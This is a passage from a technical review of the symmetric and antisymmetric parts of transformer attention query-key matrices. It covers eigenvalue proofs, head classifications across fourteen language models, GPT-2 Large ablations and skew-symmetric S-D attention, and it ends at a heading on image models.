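*Attention Geometry* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. It compares three decoders of about 200 million parameters in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a free directed component and a symmetric component whose eigenvalues all have the same sign came within 0.0021 bits per byte of standard attention. A model with a distance-based score and no free directed component was 0.0150 worse than standard attention. This suggests that a directed component helps next-token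 prediction, although these two models also differ in their symmetric component.

A small change in average loss can accompany a larger change in a particular ability. In a separate experiment, the researchers restricted a trained standard-attention model's scores to the form with a symmetric and a directed component, then adapted the model for 3,000 steps. After they lifted the restriction and trained it for another 1,000 steps, its accuracy at induction (continuing a sequence that occurred earlier in the text) rose from 0.57 to 0.83, while its loss fell only from 0.6657 to 0.6619 bits per byte. The restricted model already had a directed component, so the gain probably came from the additional freedom in the symmetric one, or from the extra training. None of these experiments shows that A encodes word order.

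### From a layer to its heads

Saponati and colleagues didn't compute M for individual heads. They multiplied the full query and key matrices of a layer, which gives the sum of the query-key matrices of its heads:

M_layer = Σ_h M_h.

A transformer never uses this sum, because each head applies the softmax to its own scores. The sum can also be much more symmetric than the individual heads. Suppose one head has the matrix uv^T, so that verbs attend to subjects, and another has vu^T, so that subjects attend to verbs. If u and v are perpendicular, each head has a symmetric share of one half, but their sum is perfectly symmetric. BERT's high symmetry scores could thus come from symmetric heads, from one-way heads that attend in opposite directions, or from both.

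*What can a Single Attention Layer Learn?* (2023) plots parts of the query-key matrices of individual BERT heads and finds that many have unusually large diagonal entries. The diagonal belongs entirely to S, so this is some evidence that these heads are symmetric. But a 768-by-768 matrix has 767 times as many entries off the diagonal as on it. If the diagonal entries are five times as large as the others, and the others are random, the symmetric share is only 0.52. The diagonal entries would have to be about 28 times as large as the others to reach the 0.76 of BERT-base's layers.

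If the heads of a layer are unrelated, the layer's symmetry score is the average of the heads' scores, weighted by their squared norms. GPT-2's median of 0.15 would then fit either a layer of twelve heads that all score 0.15 or a layer with one perfectly symmetric head and eleven that score 0.07. The head in *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, whose attention apparently comes almost entirely from S, is therefore compatible with GPT-2's low median. Differences between layer medians are evidence about how training shapes a model as a whole, but the symmetry of a particular head has to be measured on that head. O'Desky did this for thousands of heads and found a bias towards symmetry in decoders too.

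## Eigenvalues of 9,512 heads in fourteen language models

O'Desky computed the query-key matrix M of every head in fourteen decoder-only models. The models are four versions of GPT-2 (including the compressed DistilGPT2), six sizes of OPT, two sizes of BLOOM, Pythia-70M and Mistral Small 24B. The head dimension n is 64, 80 or 128, and the token dimension N ranges from 512 to 5,120.

GPT-2 and OPT use learned position vectors and BLOOM uses ALiBi, so each of their heads has a single M. Pythia and Mistral use rotary positions. O'Desky analyzes only the distance-zero matrix M_0 for these two, so their results are less informative about how different tokens attend to each other. O'Desky also leaves the trained gains of layer normalization out of M. This omission can affect the sizes of the eigenvalues of S but not their signs.

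### Why positive and negative eigenvalues come in equal numbers

In all 9,512 heads, S has exactly n positive and n negative eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. O'Desky proves that this follows from how heads are built, provided that the stacked map, which sends a token vector x to its query and key (q_x, k_x), is surjective. Surjective here means that every possible pair of a query and a key comes from some x. This condition requires N to be at least 2n, and when N is that large, almost all weights satisfy it.

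One way to see the result is to write a token's score with itself as a difference of squares:

x^T S x = q_x · k_x = |q_x + k_x|^2/4 - |q_x - k_x|^2/4.

The vectors x with k_x = -q_x satisfy n linear conditions, so they form a space of dimension at least N - n. None of them has a positive score with itself. The eigenvectors of S with positive eigenvalues span a space in which every nonzero vector has a positive score with itself. The two spaces therefore share only the zero vector, and their dimensions add up to at most N, so S has at most n positive eigenvalues. It also has at most n negative eigenvalues, by the same argument applied to the vectors with k_x = q_x.

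S also cannot have fewer than n positive or n negative eigenvalues. Surjectivity lets us pick, for each of n independent queries q, a vector x with q_x = k_x = q. These n vectors span a space in which every nonzero vector has the positive self-score |q_x|^2. If S had fewer than n positive eigenvalues, its other eigenvectors would span more than N - n dimensions, so their span would share a nonzero vector with this space. This is impossible because no combination of those eigenvectors has a positive self-score. So S has exactly n positive eigenvalues, and the same argument with k_x = -q_x shows that it has exactly n negative ones.

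A head with W_Q = W_K is an exception. Each vector's query and key are equal, so S has no negative eigenvalues. With rotary positions, the equal numbers still hold for M_d at every distance d, because rotating the keys keeps the stacked map surjective.

Heads with random weights also have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, so no such count, including the one in *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, shows what a head has learned.

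### Two parts that use the same directions

M has rank n, but S has rank 2n. So does A. From its definition,

2 x^T A y = q_x · k_y - k_x · q_y,

and if this is zero for every y, surjectivity forces both q_x and k_x to be zero. The same is true of S. Both parts therefore ignore exactly the same vectors, those with zero query and zero key, and act on the same 2n-dimensional space.

In GPT-2 small, the split turns a rank-64 matrix M into two rank-128 matrices, S and A, that use the same 128 directions. The singular value decomposition instead breaks M into 64 rank-one matrices. Because S and A add up to a rank-64 matrix, they must cancel exactly on a 64-dimensional part of their shared space, much as they cancel for the subject in the verb-subject lookup.

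S and A have little independence. A 768-by-768 matrix of rank 64 has 94,208 degrees of freedom, of which S alone fixes 90,176 and A alone fixes 90,048. Once S is known, the remaining 4,032 only determine which combinations of its directions serve as queries and which as keys. It is therefore misleading to treat S and A as two modules, one for similarity and one for order, that training could adjust separately.

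### The bias towards symmetry

Training affects the relative sizes of the two parts. Depending on the model, 76 to 99 percent of heads have a symmetric share above the random baseline of about one half, compared with roughly half of heads if the weights were random. Some heads are almost entirely symmetric. These percentages measure how common the bias toward symmetry is but not how strong it is, since a head with a share of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.95.

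The result extends Saponati and colleagues' finding from whole layers to individual heads. Their symmetry theorem covers only models that predict a token from the context on both sides of it, so O'Desky lists the bias in decoders as unexplained. Each outer product that next-token training adds to M has a symmetric share of at least one half. This may partly explain the bias, but it doesn't determine how large the bias should be after many updates.

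### The spectra of S and A

O'Desky next sorted the positive eigenvalues of each S by size, and did the same for the absolute values of the negative ones. The two lists are roughly proportional. When one list is rescaled to match the other's norm, the median difference between them is 13 percent of that norm, and the difference is between 5 and 33 percent for most heads.

The spectrum of A also closely follows that of S. If we sort the absolute eigenvalues of S and the singular values of A, the correlation between the two lists has a median between 0.986 and 0.997, depending on the model. The most common singular value of A is close to the geometric mean of the most common positive and negative eigenvalues of S, with a median ratio of 1.01 to 1.05.

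Random weights also produce a correlation of 0.99 between the sorted eigenvalues of S and A. Hazarika and Paul (2025), in *Limiting Spectral Distribution of the Commutator of Two Data Matrices*, study the sum and the difference of X_1 X_2^T and its transpose, where X_1 and X_2 are independent random matrices. With X_1 = W_Q and X_2 = W_K, these are S and A up to a constant factor. As N and n grow in a fixed ratio, the eigenvalues of both matrices approach the same distribution, except that those of A are imaginary. For large random heads, the correlation between the sorted lists therefore approaches 1. Sorting also raises the correlation, because two declining lists tend to correlate even if they are unrelated. O'Desky lists the correlation as unexplained and gives no random baseline for it, but most of it may have little to do with training.

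Correlation between W_Q and W_K can explain why the positive eigenvalues are larger in magnitude than the negative ones in many trained heads, which independent random weights cannot. If each entry of W_K has correlation r with the corresponding entry of W_Q, Hazarika and Paul show that every eigenvalue of A is multiplied by sqrt(1 - r^2), which leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. When N is much larger than n, the difference of squares above implies that the positive eigenvalues of S are multiplied by roughly 1 + r and the negative ones by roughly 1 - r. The geometric mean of these two factors is sqrt(1 - r^2), the same as the factor for A.

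This simple model uses a single number to reproduce the bias towards symmetry, the proportional lists and the geometric mean. With the dimensions of GPT-2 small, r = 0.4 gives a symmetric share of about 0.59. Trained weights aren't random draws, so the model doesn't explain how training produces these patterns, but it suggests that they could have a common cause.

### The profile of a head

To compare heads, O'Desky summarizes each M with a profile of four numbers that add up to 1. One is the antisymmetric share, ||A||^2/||M||^2, and the other three add up to the symmetric share.

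To compute them, match the largest positive eigenvalue of S with the largest negative one, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. A pair with absolute values p and m contributes p^2 + m^2 to the squared norm, which we can write as

p^2 + m^2 = 2pm + (p - m)^2.

The term 2pm counts towards the balanced share. The term (p - m)^2 counts towards the positive share if p is larger and towards the negative share if m is larger. Dividing everything by ||M||^2 gives the profile.

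In the toy head, S has eigenvalues 3 and -1, ||A||^2 is 2 and ||M||^2 is 12. The balanced share is 6/12 and the positive share is 4/12. The small heads built by hand have simpler profiles:

| Matrix | Antisymmetric | Balanced | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy head | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Matching one feature, uu^T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bracket swap, uv^T + vu^T | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
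| Verb-subject lookup, uv^T | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Random weights | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | about 0 | about 0 |

The profile separates similarity matching from partner matching, which the symmetric share can't do because both are perfectly symmetric. But the profile can't distinguish the verb-subject lookup from random weights. Like the symmetric share, it can change if we stretch the token space, and it differs between the three punctuation heads.

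### Three types of heads

O'Desky sorts heads into three types by the profile of S alone. A head is balanced (Type II) if the positive and negative shares of S add up to at most 0.02. Otherwise it is positive (Type I+) or negative (Type I-), depending on which of these shares is larger. Pooling the models of each family gives:

| Family | Positions | Heads | Positive | Balanced | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
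| GPT-2 (4 models) | learned | 1,320 | 56.7% | 25.8% | 17.4% |
| OPT (6 models) | learned | 4,944 | 75.2% | 13.1% | 11.6% |
| BLOOM (2 models) | ALiBi | 1,920 | 26.5% | 52.6% | 21.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | rotary | 1,280 | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.5% |
| Pythia-70M | partly rotary | 48 | 18.8% | 50.0% | 31.2% |
| All | | 9,512 | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

More than half of the heads belong to OPT models, so the last row mostly reflects that family. Across the other eight models, 45 percent of heads are balanced and only 38 percent are positive.

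The types are also less distinct than their names suggest. If a head's positive and negative eigenvalues are exactly proportional, the head stops being balanced once the magnitudes in one list are about 22 percent larger than those in the other. A single lookup reaches this threshold when its query and key features overlap by only 0.1, which corresponds to a symmetric share of 0.505. A "positive" head can therefore be far from pure similarity matching.

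Positive heads are most common in the two families with learned positions. This may be because M compares position vectors in these models, and attending to nearby positions favors positive eigenvalues, as in the previous-token head built on a circle. With ALiBi, M doesn't need to compare position vectors. But the smaller GPT-2 models don't fit the pattern well. Only 37 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small are positive, and DistilGPT2 has more negative heads than positive ones. The families also differ in training data and size, so the table can't isolate the effect of position encoding.

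### Many lookups with the profile of one

A single lookup whose features have overlap t has an antisymmetric share and a balanced share of (1 - t^2)/2 each. The remaining t^2 is positive or negative, depending on the sign of t. In thirteen of the fourteen models, trained heads cluster near this family of profiles. (The exception is OPT-350M.)

This is puzzling because trained heads are nothing like single lookups. O'Desky measures their effective rank with the participation ratio,

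(Σ σ_i^2)^2 / Σ σ_i^4,

where the σ_i are the singular values of M. It is 1 for a single lookup and n for n lookups of equal strength. The median over all heads is 48.5, and fewer than 1 percent of heads are below 2.

Random weights would give about 55 in GPT-2 small, about 120 in the models with n = 128, and about 51 in Pythia-70M, the lowest of the fourteen. So at least half of the heads are more concentrated than random ones, though still far from rank one. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished blog post, uses the same measure and finds that most GPT-2 heads are close to the random value, while larger models fall further below it.

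The profile doesn't show how many lookups a head contains, which partly resolves the puzzle. Suppose a head consists of 64 lookups, each in its own plane, with the planes mutually perpendicular. If every lookup has the same overlap t, each contributes eigenvalues proportional to 1 + t and -(1 - t) to S, whatever its strength. The head then has exactly the profile of a single lookup, even though its effective rank can be as high as 64. If half of the lookups had overlap 1 and the other half -1, with equal strengths, the head would be perfectly balanced and symmetric, like the bracket swap.

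Many lookups with similar overlaps and little interaction should therefore produce a profile near this family. Random weights meet these conditions with overlaps near 0, and the correlated weights described above meet them with overlaps near r. O'Desky gives a related partial explanation by proving that the profile of S approaches the family's symmetric counterpart when the positive and negative eigenvalues of S are large random samples from the same distribution, up to scale. The theorem doesn't cover A, so it doesn't explain why the antisymmetric share stays so close to the balanced share. It is also unclear why training would give the lookups in a head similar overlaps.

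### Sorting heads by singular values

Darveshi (2025), in *Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models*, classifies heads without splitting M. The paper groups the heads of Qwen3 models into six classes by the distribution of M's squared singular values. Within each class, the average distribution is close to a gamma distribution, which is a skewed, single-peaked curve. Darveshi chose six classes to keep the plots readable and does not test whether the classes have different functions, leaving that to future work.

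O'Desky cites this study as a fit to the absolute eigenvalues of M, which generally differ from the values the study fitted. O'Desky finds that gamma curves also describe the absolute eigenvalues of M and the singular values of A. The eigenvalues of S form two gamma-shaped humps, one on each side of zero. However, lognormal and Weibull curves fit about equally well, so the gamma shape is weak evidence about what produces these distributions.

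In *Autonomy-of-Heads*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) predict a head's behavior from its effective rank, which they define as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1. They predict that heads with low effective rank retrieve information from anywhere in a text, while heads with high effective rank attend mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

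To test this, Yang and colleagues hid a passkey in texts of about 32,000 tokens and restricted a growing number of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the first 128 and the most recent 256 tokens. Retrieval collapsed quickly when they restricted the heads with the lowest effective rank first. Starting with the highest had little effect, and a random order fell in between. The classification ignores rotary positions, but they report that including them barely changes the ranking of the heads.

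This is stronger evidence than a cluster plot because it predicts the result of an intervention. But it doesn't support the split into S and A, because singular values don't depend on how the query directions line up with the key directions. They are the same for uu^T, which matches a feature with itself, and uv^T, which is a one-way lookup.

### From spectrum to function

O'Desky considers the profile useful for classifying heads but cautions that such measures "do not by themselves identify what a head computes." The study doesn't compare the three types with what the heads attend to. It reports that the types correspond well to the principal components of GPT-2's eigenvalue lists, but both come from the same eigenvalues.

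Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, makes the missing comparison between ||A||/||M|| and attention behavior in seven models. Li measured how strongly each head attends to the previous token, to earlier copies of the current token (duplicates), and to the tokens that followed those copies (induction). In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between ||A||/||M|| and these scores is 0.47 for previous-token attention, -0.59 for duplicates and -0.50 for induction. The first two results fit the popular interpretation that S represents similarity and A represents order.

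Li had predicted the opposite result for induction heads. They probably behave this way because an earlier head copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's vector. The induction head then only has to match the current token with that copied information, which is a form of similarity matching. A head can therefore help continue a sequence in the right order even if its own M is fairly symmetric.

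The results for previous-token heads also depend on how a model encodes position. Li measured how much of the eigenvalues of M is imaginary. By this measure, the five strongest previous-token heads typically rank in about the top fifth of all heads in each of the three rotary models, but in roughly the bottom quarter in models with learned positions or ALiBi. The circle head shows why they can rank low with learned positions. Its M is a rotation by a small angle φ, with eigenvalues cos φ ± i sin φ, so the imaginary part is small even though it determines which token gets the attention.

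In the rotary models, these heads rank high mostly because they still look random on this measure while other heads have changed. Li followed Pythia-410M and Pythia-160M through training and found that every head starts at the random value. Previous-token attention and its spectral signature appear at about the same time, and the typical head moves well below the random value only afterwards. Before that point, the spectrum didn't reliably identify which head would become the previous-token head.

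Li also trained two-layer models with a penalty that almost eliminated A. The models still learned induction, but those with learned positions took 1,740 steps instead of 600. With rotary positions, the delay was smaller, and the previous-token head attended much as it did without the penalty, because M_d can distinguish the two directions in a text even when M_0 is symmetric. A large symmetric share of M_0 therefore doesn't show that a rotary head ignores order, which limits what we can conclude from O'Desky's results for Pythia and Mistral.

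Finally, Li removed S or A from one GPT-2 head at a time. The resulting increases in loss on ordinary text, summed over all 144 heads, were 2.60 for S and 0.39 for A. But removing A from one induction head (layer 5, head 1) raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.21 to 1.77. None of the spectral measures Li tried predicted which heads would depend on A in this way. Even the size of A had a rank correlation of about 0.1 or less with the damage from removing it.

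## Removing each part from GPT-2 Large, and a model that keeps them separate

While Li changed one head at a time, Jamil and Kapadia removed each part from the whole of GPT-2 Large. They also trained a new type of attention that keeps the two parts separate from the start. They split the token-by-token score table, and call its antisymmetric part "routing" and its symmetric part "filtering."

### A survey on six short texts

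Jamil and Kapadia first surveyed 1,776 heads in Pythia-410M, BERT and three sizes of GPT-2. For each head, they split the score table of a text and computed ρ, the norm of the antisymmetric part divided by the norm of the symmetric part. The median ρ is below 0.7 in the GPT-2 models, about 0.7 in BERT and 0.39 in Pythia-410M. A ρ of 0.7 corresponds to a symmetric share of 0.67, so the symmetric part is larger in a typical head of every model.

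This fits the bias towards symmetry that O'Desky found in the weights. But the contrast between encoders and decoders does not appear here. Saponati and colleagues measured a symmetric share of 0.76 for BERT-base and 0.58 for GPT-2, while here BERT is no more symmetric than GPT-2. Both results can be right, because ρ also depends on how similar a text's token vectors are, which differs between models.

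ρ can also change without any change in attention. A constant added to every score in a table cancels in the softmax, but it belongs entirely to the symmetric part.

The survey averaged each head's values over six texts of 10 to 49 tokens (184 in total), one of which is "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." Six texts are a small sample of what a head does, but their shortness is a bigger problem for the survey's other finding. Jamil and Kapadia report that the antisymmetric part has an effective rank well below what the weights allow, which is 128 for a head dimension of 64. But the score table of a ten-token text cannot have a rank above 10, and the limit for the longest text is 48, because antisymmetric matrices have even rank. The limit averages 30 over the six texts, so much of the gap between the measured ranks and 128 comes from the length of the texts. Comparing the heads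 with random weights on the same texts would show how much of the gap remains.

### Deleting and truncating each part

The ablations in GPT-2 Large are stronger evidence, because they measure how the model's predictions change. Jamil and Kapadia intercepted the score tables while the model ran, split them, and either deleted one part or kept only its largest singular values. They left the other part intact and did not retrain the model. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, on Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 14 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

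| What remains of the reduced part | Perplexity, antisymmetric part reduced | Perplexity, symmetric part reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Rank 32 | 14.6 | 15.2 |
| Rank 8 | 18 | 88 |
| Rank 4 | 22 | 500 |
| Nothing | 985 | 12,034 |

Removing either part makes GPT-2 Large unusable, but removing the symmetric part does more damage. It adds 6.7 to the loss that the model was trained to reduce, while removing the antisymmetric part adds 4.2. Jamil and Kapadia conclude that the symmetric part, which has the larger norm, is also functionally more important. They describe its removal as about 12 times worse, but this ratio exaggerates the difference.

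Jamil and Kapadia did not compare the deletions with random changes of the same size, so the symmetric part may matter more only because it is larger. The rise in perplexity also doesn't show what either part computes.

The truncations are more informative because they show that 32 dimensions of either part, out of a possible 128 in this model, are enough for nearly normal performance. The steepest recovery is at the bottom of the table, where restoring four dimensions of the antisymmetric part lowers perplexity from 985 to 22. Four dimensions form only two planes, so the structure that matters most for performance is simple.

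One possible explanation is a preference for certain keys that all queries share, like the avoidance of punctuation in the three heads with identical attention. A matrix that contains only such a preference, -ea^T, has half of its squared norm in the symmetric part and half in the antisymmetric part. Deleting either part halves the preference, and a single plane of the antisymmetric part is enough to restore it. If this happens in GPT-2 Large, the ablation's effect has little to do with order or direction. Adding back only the shared preference after deleting the antisymmetric part would test this.

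### Scores that the model never uses

The split compares each score with its mirror image in the table, and in a decoder such as GPT-2 Large, the causal mask always discards one of the two. Consider a head that uses these scores on a text with three tokens:

```
| 1        |
| 3  1     |
| 2  4  1  |
```

The third token gives the three tokens weights of 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. These weights stay the same whatever we write in the three empty places. If we fill them with mirror images of the used scores, the table is symmetric. If we fill them with the negatives of the mirror images, the table is antisymmetric apart from its diagonal:

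```
| 1  3  2 |        | 1  -3  -2 |
| 3  1  4 |        | 3   1  -4 |
| 2  4  1 |        | 2   4   1 |
```

Deleting the antisymmetric part replaces every used score with the average of itself and an unused one. Deleting the symmetric part replaces it with half the difference between the two, and sets each token's score with itself to zero. The effect on the third token depends on the unused scores:

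| Unused scores | Weights after deleting the antisymmetric part | Weights after deleting the symmetric part |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror images (3, 2, 4) | 0.11, 0.84, 0.04 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Negatives (-3, -2, -4) | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.12, 0.87, 0.02 |
| Unrelated (0, 6, -2) | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.95, 0.05 |

In the last row, deleting the antisymmetric part makes the third token attend to the first token instead of the second. The original head did not favor the first token. The preference comes from the first token's score of 6 for the third, which the mask had blocked. Some of the damage in GPT-2 Large may have the same cause, since the ablation lets previously masked scores affect the softmax.

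The survey has the same weakness. The symmetric share depends on the products of mirror-image scores, such as the score from token i to token j and the score from j to i. A decoder uses only one score in each such pair away from the diagonal. So for GPT-2 and Pythia, ρ mostly measures how closely the scores the model uses resemble those it discards.

### Do the weights settle the unused scores?

Jamil and Kapadia split the table before applying the mask because the mask would otherwise flood both parts with artifacts. They are right about this. The mask sets the discarded scores to minus infinity, which leaves nothing sensible to average. Replacing them with zeros doesn't help either, because every used score between different tokens would then split into two equal halves, whatever the head does. (*Self-Attention as Transport* splits the attention map after the softmax, where a causal mask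 leaves exactly such zeros.)

A better defense of the unmasked table is that the same matrix M produces both the used and unused halves of the scores, so the unused half is not arbitrary. A score that GPT-2 discards in one text resembles one that it uses when the same words come in the opposite order. The two halves also can't vary much independently, because a matrix of rank 64 in GPT-2 Large has only 159,744 degrees of freedom, while each head uses 524,800 scores in a text of 1,024 tokens.

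Ilin and Richtárik (2026) provide some practical support for this defense in *QK-Wanda*. They choose which query and key weights to delete from a language model by estimating how much each deletion would change the score table. Counting only the scores that survive the causal mask did not produce consistently better pruned models than counting the full table.

But the defense has limits. GPT-2's token vectors include position, and a query at position 10 never attends to a key at position 30. Training therefore never uses the scores for such pairs, though M does constrain them. In later layers, a token's vector also contains information about earlier tokens, so swapping the query and key roles of two vectors is not equivalent to swapping the two words in the text.

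*Token Prepending* (2024) suggests how unprepared a decoder is for these scores. The paper tests how well a language model's internal vectors capture sentence similarity. The average result fell from 76.86 with the usual mask to 43.70 when the tokens of the input sentence could also attend to later tokens, without any retraining. The unused scores may not explain the whole drop, since later layers also received mixtures of information they had never seen in training.

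A further problem is that the perplexities of 985 and 12,034 depend on GPT-2 Large's key biases, which have no effect on the intact model's predictions. The key bias adds the same number to all of a query's scores, so it doesn't change where the query attends. But this number varies from query to query, and averaging the table of scores with its mirror image turns differences between queries into differences between keys. Deleting either part therefore makes the key bias affect where tokens attend.

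An easy control would be to set the key biases to zero, repeat both deletions and see how much the results change. Repeating the deletions in BERT, which uses every score in the table, would avoid the problem of the causal mask but not the problem of the biases.

### An antisymmetric table minus a diagonal

Jamil and Kapadia also built a model in which the two parts cannot mix. They replaced the usual score table with

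L = R - D,

where R is antisymmetric and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. They call this S-D attention, with S for skew-symmetric. The entry d_i of D depends on token i and is never smaller than a fixed offset, which they set to 0.05.

This model's "filtering" is much more limited than GPT-2's. The only symmetric part is -D, which lowers each token's score with itself. All scores between different tokens come from R, so two tokens with identical vectors have a score of zero with each other. This means a head cannot find copies of a word just by matching vectors.

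For any single text, however, the form R - D rules out no causal attention map. We can subtract 2 from every score in the three-token example without changing the attention. The used scores become (-1), (1, -1) and (0, 2, -1). We then fill the unused places with the negatives of their mirror images:

```
| -1  -1   0 |
|  1  -1  -2 |
|  0   2  -1 |
```

This table is an antisymmetric table minus the identity matrix, and it produces exactly the same attention as before. The same steps work for any scores under a causal mask, so the restriction matters only because the model has to produce the tables for all texts with one set of weights.

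In practice, the S-D model performed worse than a standard model with about 125 million parameters. On a collection of web pages, the standard model reached a perplexity of 27.87, while the S-D model reached 31.14 with LayerNorm (12 percent worse) and 37.39 without it (34 percent worse).

Kayyam and colleagues imposed the opposite restriction, symmetric scores with W_Q = W_K, on a language model with 300 million parameters, and perplexity rose by only 4.9 percent, from 5.11 to 5.36. The two experiments differ in data and model size, but both drops in performance are tiny compared with those from deleting either part in GPT-2 Large. A model trained without one part can largely compensate with the other. The collapse of GPT-2 Large therefore shows how much that model relies on each part, but it doesn't show that language modeling requires each part.

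Kayyam and colleagues attribute the loss to symmetric scores, which they say break the directionality that causal language modeling needs. But they write that the causal mask already enforces asymmetry, and give this as their reason for not testing their asymmetric position terms on language models. Their tied models also lack negative eigenvalues, which could explain the 4.9 percent just as well.

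### What the stability proof guarantees

Jamil and Kapadia emphasize that no eigenvalue of L has a positive real part. To see why, let v be an eigenvector of length one with eigenvalue λ, both possibly complex, and write v* for the conjugate transpose of v. Then λ = v*Lv = v*Rv - v*Dv. Since R is real and antisymmetric, v*Rv is purely imaginary. The real part of λ is therefore

-v*Dv = -Σ d_i |v_i|^2,

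which is at most minus the smallest d_i.

This form comes from work on physical systems. Jamil and Kapadia (2026) used it in *Interpretable Physics Extraction from Data for Linear Dynamical Systems* to model electrical circuits whose state x changes at the rate Lx. R describes energy moving between parts of the circuit, and D describes energy loss. The squared length of x changes at the rate -2x^T D x, so it never grows. *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already used antisymmetric weights with a small damping term to keep signals stable across many layers. In both the circuits and these networks, the matrix acts on the state itself.

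Attention never multiplies the token vectors by L directly. It first applies the mask and the softmax to L, which produces positive weights that sum to one. Each token then receives a weighted average of vectors, which cannot be longer than the longest of them. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) proves that this averaging never expands its inputs, for any scores. The eigenvalues of the score table also don't determine the attention. For two tokens, a table of zeros has only zero eigenvalues. Adding 5 to every score changes one eigenvalue to 10, but both tokens still divide their attention equally.

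The training runs also suggest that something other than the bound keeps the model stable. The bound holds even without the offset, because the rest of d_i is always positive. Yet all three runs without an offset broke down, after 3,350, 8,450 and 18,000 steps. With an offset of 0.01, one of three runs succeeded, and with 0.05 all three did. Jamil and Kapadia attribute the failures to the difficulty of computing eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis. But softmax attention doesn't involve computing eigenvalues, so it is unclear how this difficulty would disrupt training.

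They also present stable training without LayerNorm as an advantage of their design, but standard attention can do this too. In *ReLU's Revival*, Jha and Reagen (2024) trained models the size of GPT-2 small on Python code without LayerNorm. Perplexity rose by 18.9 percent with GELU, GPT-2's usual activation function, and by 9.2 percent when they also switched to the simpler ReLU. In the S-D model, removing LayerNorm raised perplexity by 20 percent. The data and text lengths differ, but there is no sign in these numbers that removing LayerNorm harms S-D attention less.

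### Rank that grows with depth

The main finding about the S-D model is that, without LayerNorm, R has an effective rank of about 2 in the first layer, and its rank rises towards the last layers. Jamil and Kapadia call this a spectral cascade and found it in models of six sizes, from 7 million to 355 million parameters. The fraction of layers where R has an effective rank of at most 5 is larger in deeper models, at 33 percent with 6 layers and 92 percent with 24.

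The pattern develops during training. In the largest model, the first layer's effective rank fell from about 100 after 1,000 steps to 4.6 after 4,000. By then, the last layer had settled at about 20. The middle layers took longer, and the fraction with low rank rose from 50 percent at step 4,000 to 92 percent at step 23,000.

A nonzero antisymmetric matrix has rank at least 2. At rank 2, the scores depend on only two numbers per token. If one of these is the same for every token, the head works like the punctuation head with the matrix ae^T - ea^T. A first-layer head with rank 2 may therefore only rank the tokens in the same order for every query. The rank alone doesn't show whether the head does this or something that depends on the pair of tokens.

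### From the S-D model to ordinary models

When Jamil and Kapadia repeated the ablations in the 125-million-parameter S-D model, the order of importance was reversed:

| Change | GPT-2 Large | S-D model |
|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric part deleted | 985 | 699 |
| Symmetric part deleted | 12,034 | 81.0 |
| Antisymmetric part cut to rank 4 | +55% | +64% |
| Symmetric part cut to rank 4 | +3,445% | +0.9% |

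The reversal follows from the design. If we delete R, a token has a score of zero with every earlier token and a negative score with itself, so it spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, whatever they are. If we delete D, all scores between different tokens remain. The last row of the table compares different kinds of matrix, a full symmetric one in GPT-2 Large and a diagonal one in the S-D model. That row is also hard to reconcile with the second. If the truncation acts on D itself, it keeps only four diagonal entries, yet it worsens the result by less than 1 percent, far less than deleting D completely.

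Jamil and Kapadia argue that standard attention has the same structure across depth, but that mixing the two parts obscures it. Alternatively, the S-D model may have developed its own solution because it could not use symmetric scores between tokens. One of their results favors this second explanation. Linearizing attention (removing the softmax's nonlinearity) in the first seven layers of the trained S-D model raised perplexity by less than 5 percent, while the same change made a standard model collapse.

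They also used the cascade to design models with ordinary queries and keys, and trained these models from scratch. Some have smaller head dimensions in early layers, rising from 8 in the first six layers to 64 in the last two. Others keep the usual dimensions but use linear attention in early layers, which takes less compute.

| Model | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | |
| Smaller heads in early layers, 65% fewer attention parameters | 30.20 | +8.4% |
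| Same plan with 15 layers, 47% fewer attention parameters | 28.97 | +3.9% |
| Linear attention in the first 4 layers | 28.25 | +1.4% |
| Linear attention in the first 7 layers | 29.83 | +7.0% |
| Linear attention in the first 10 layers | 31.15 | +11.8% |

Early layers can evidently work with smaller heads or linear attention, but these experiments don't show whether the cascade's plan is better than other ways of reducing attention by the same amount. All the models with smaller heads follow that plan, and linear attention always starts in the first layer. A useful comparison would be a model with a head dimension of about 23 in every layer, which would have the same attention budget as the first of the smaller models. Harder tests would be to reverse the plan, so that the last layers have the smallest heads, or to use linear attention in the last four layers instead of the first four.

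One could also look for the cascade in ordinary weights. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models piece by piece, training the model a little further after each removal. For GPT-2 Large, this took 600 steps and raised the loss on web text by 0.014 compared with a model that had the same further training but kept LayerNorm. Measuring the rank of the antisymmetric part in each layer of both models, on long texts, would show whether LayerNorm hides a cascade in standard attention. Finding one would support Jamil and Kapadia more strongly than finding none would count against them, because 600 steps may be too few for the heads to reorganize. In the 355-million-parameter S-D model, the low-rank layers took 23,000 steps to spread.

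## Editing each part in image models

Deleting S or A throughout GPT-2 Large damaged everything the model does, so it couldn't show what either part contributes to a particular behavior. Two studies of image models make smaller changes and look for specific effects. Tiwari and colleagues remove the strongest components of M, S or A in models that describe images, to stop them from mentioning objects that aren't there. *Balancing Fidelity and Diversity in Diffusion Models via Symmetric Attention Decomposition* (Cho, Han and Jin, 2026) strengthens or weakens the antisymmetric part of the scores in models that generate images.

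### Counting objects that are not in the image

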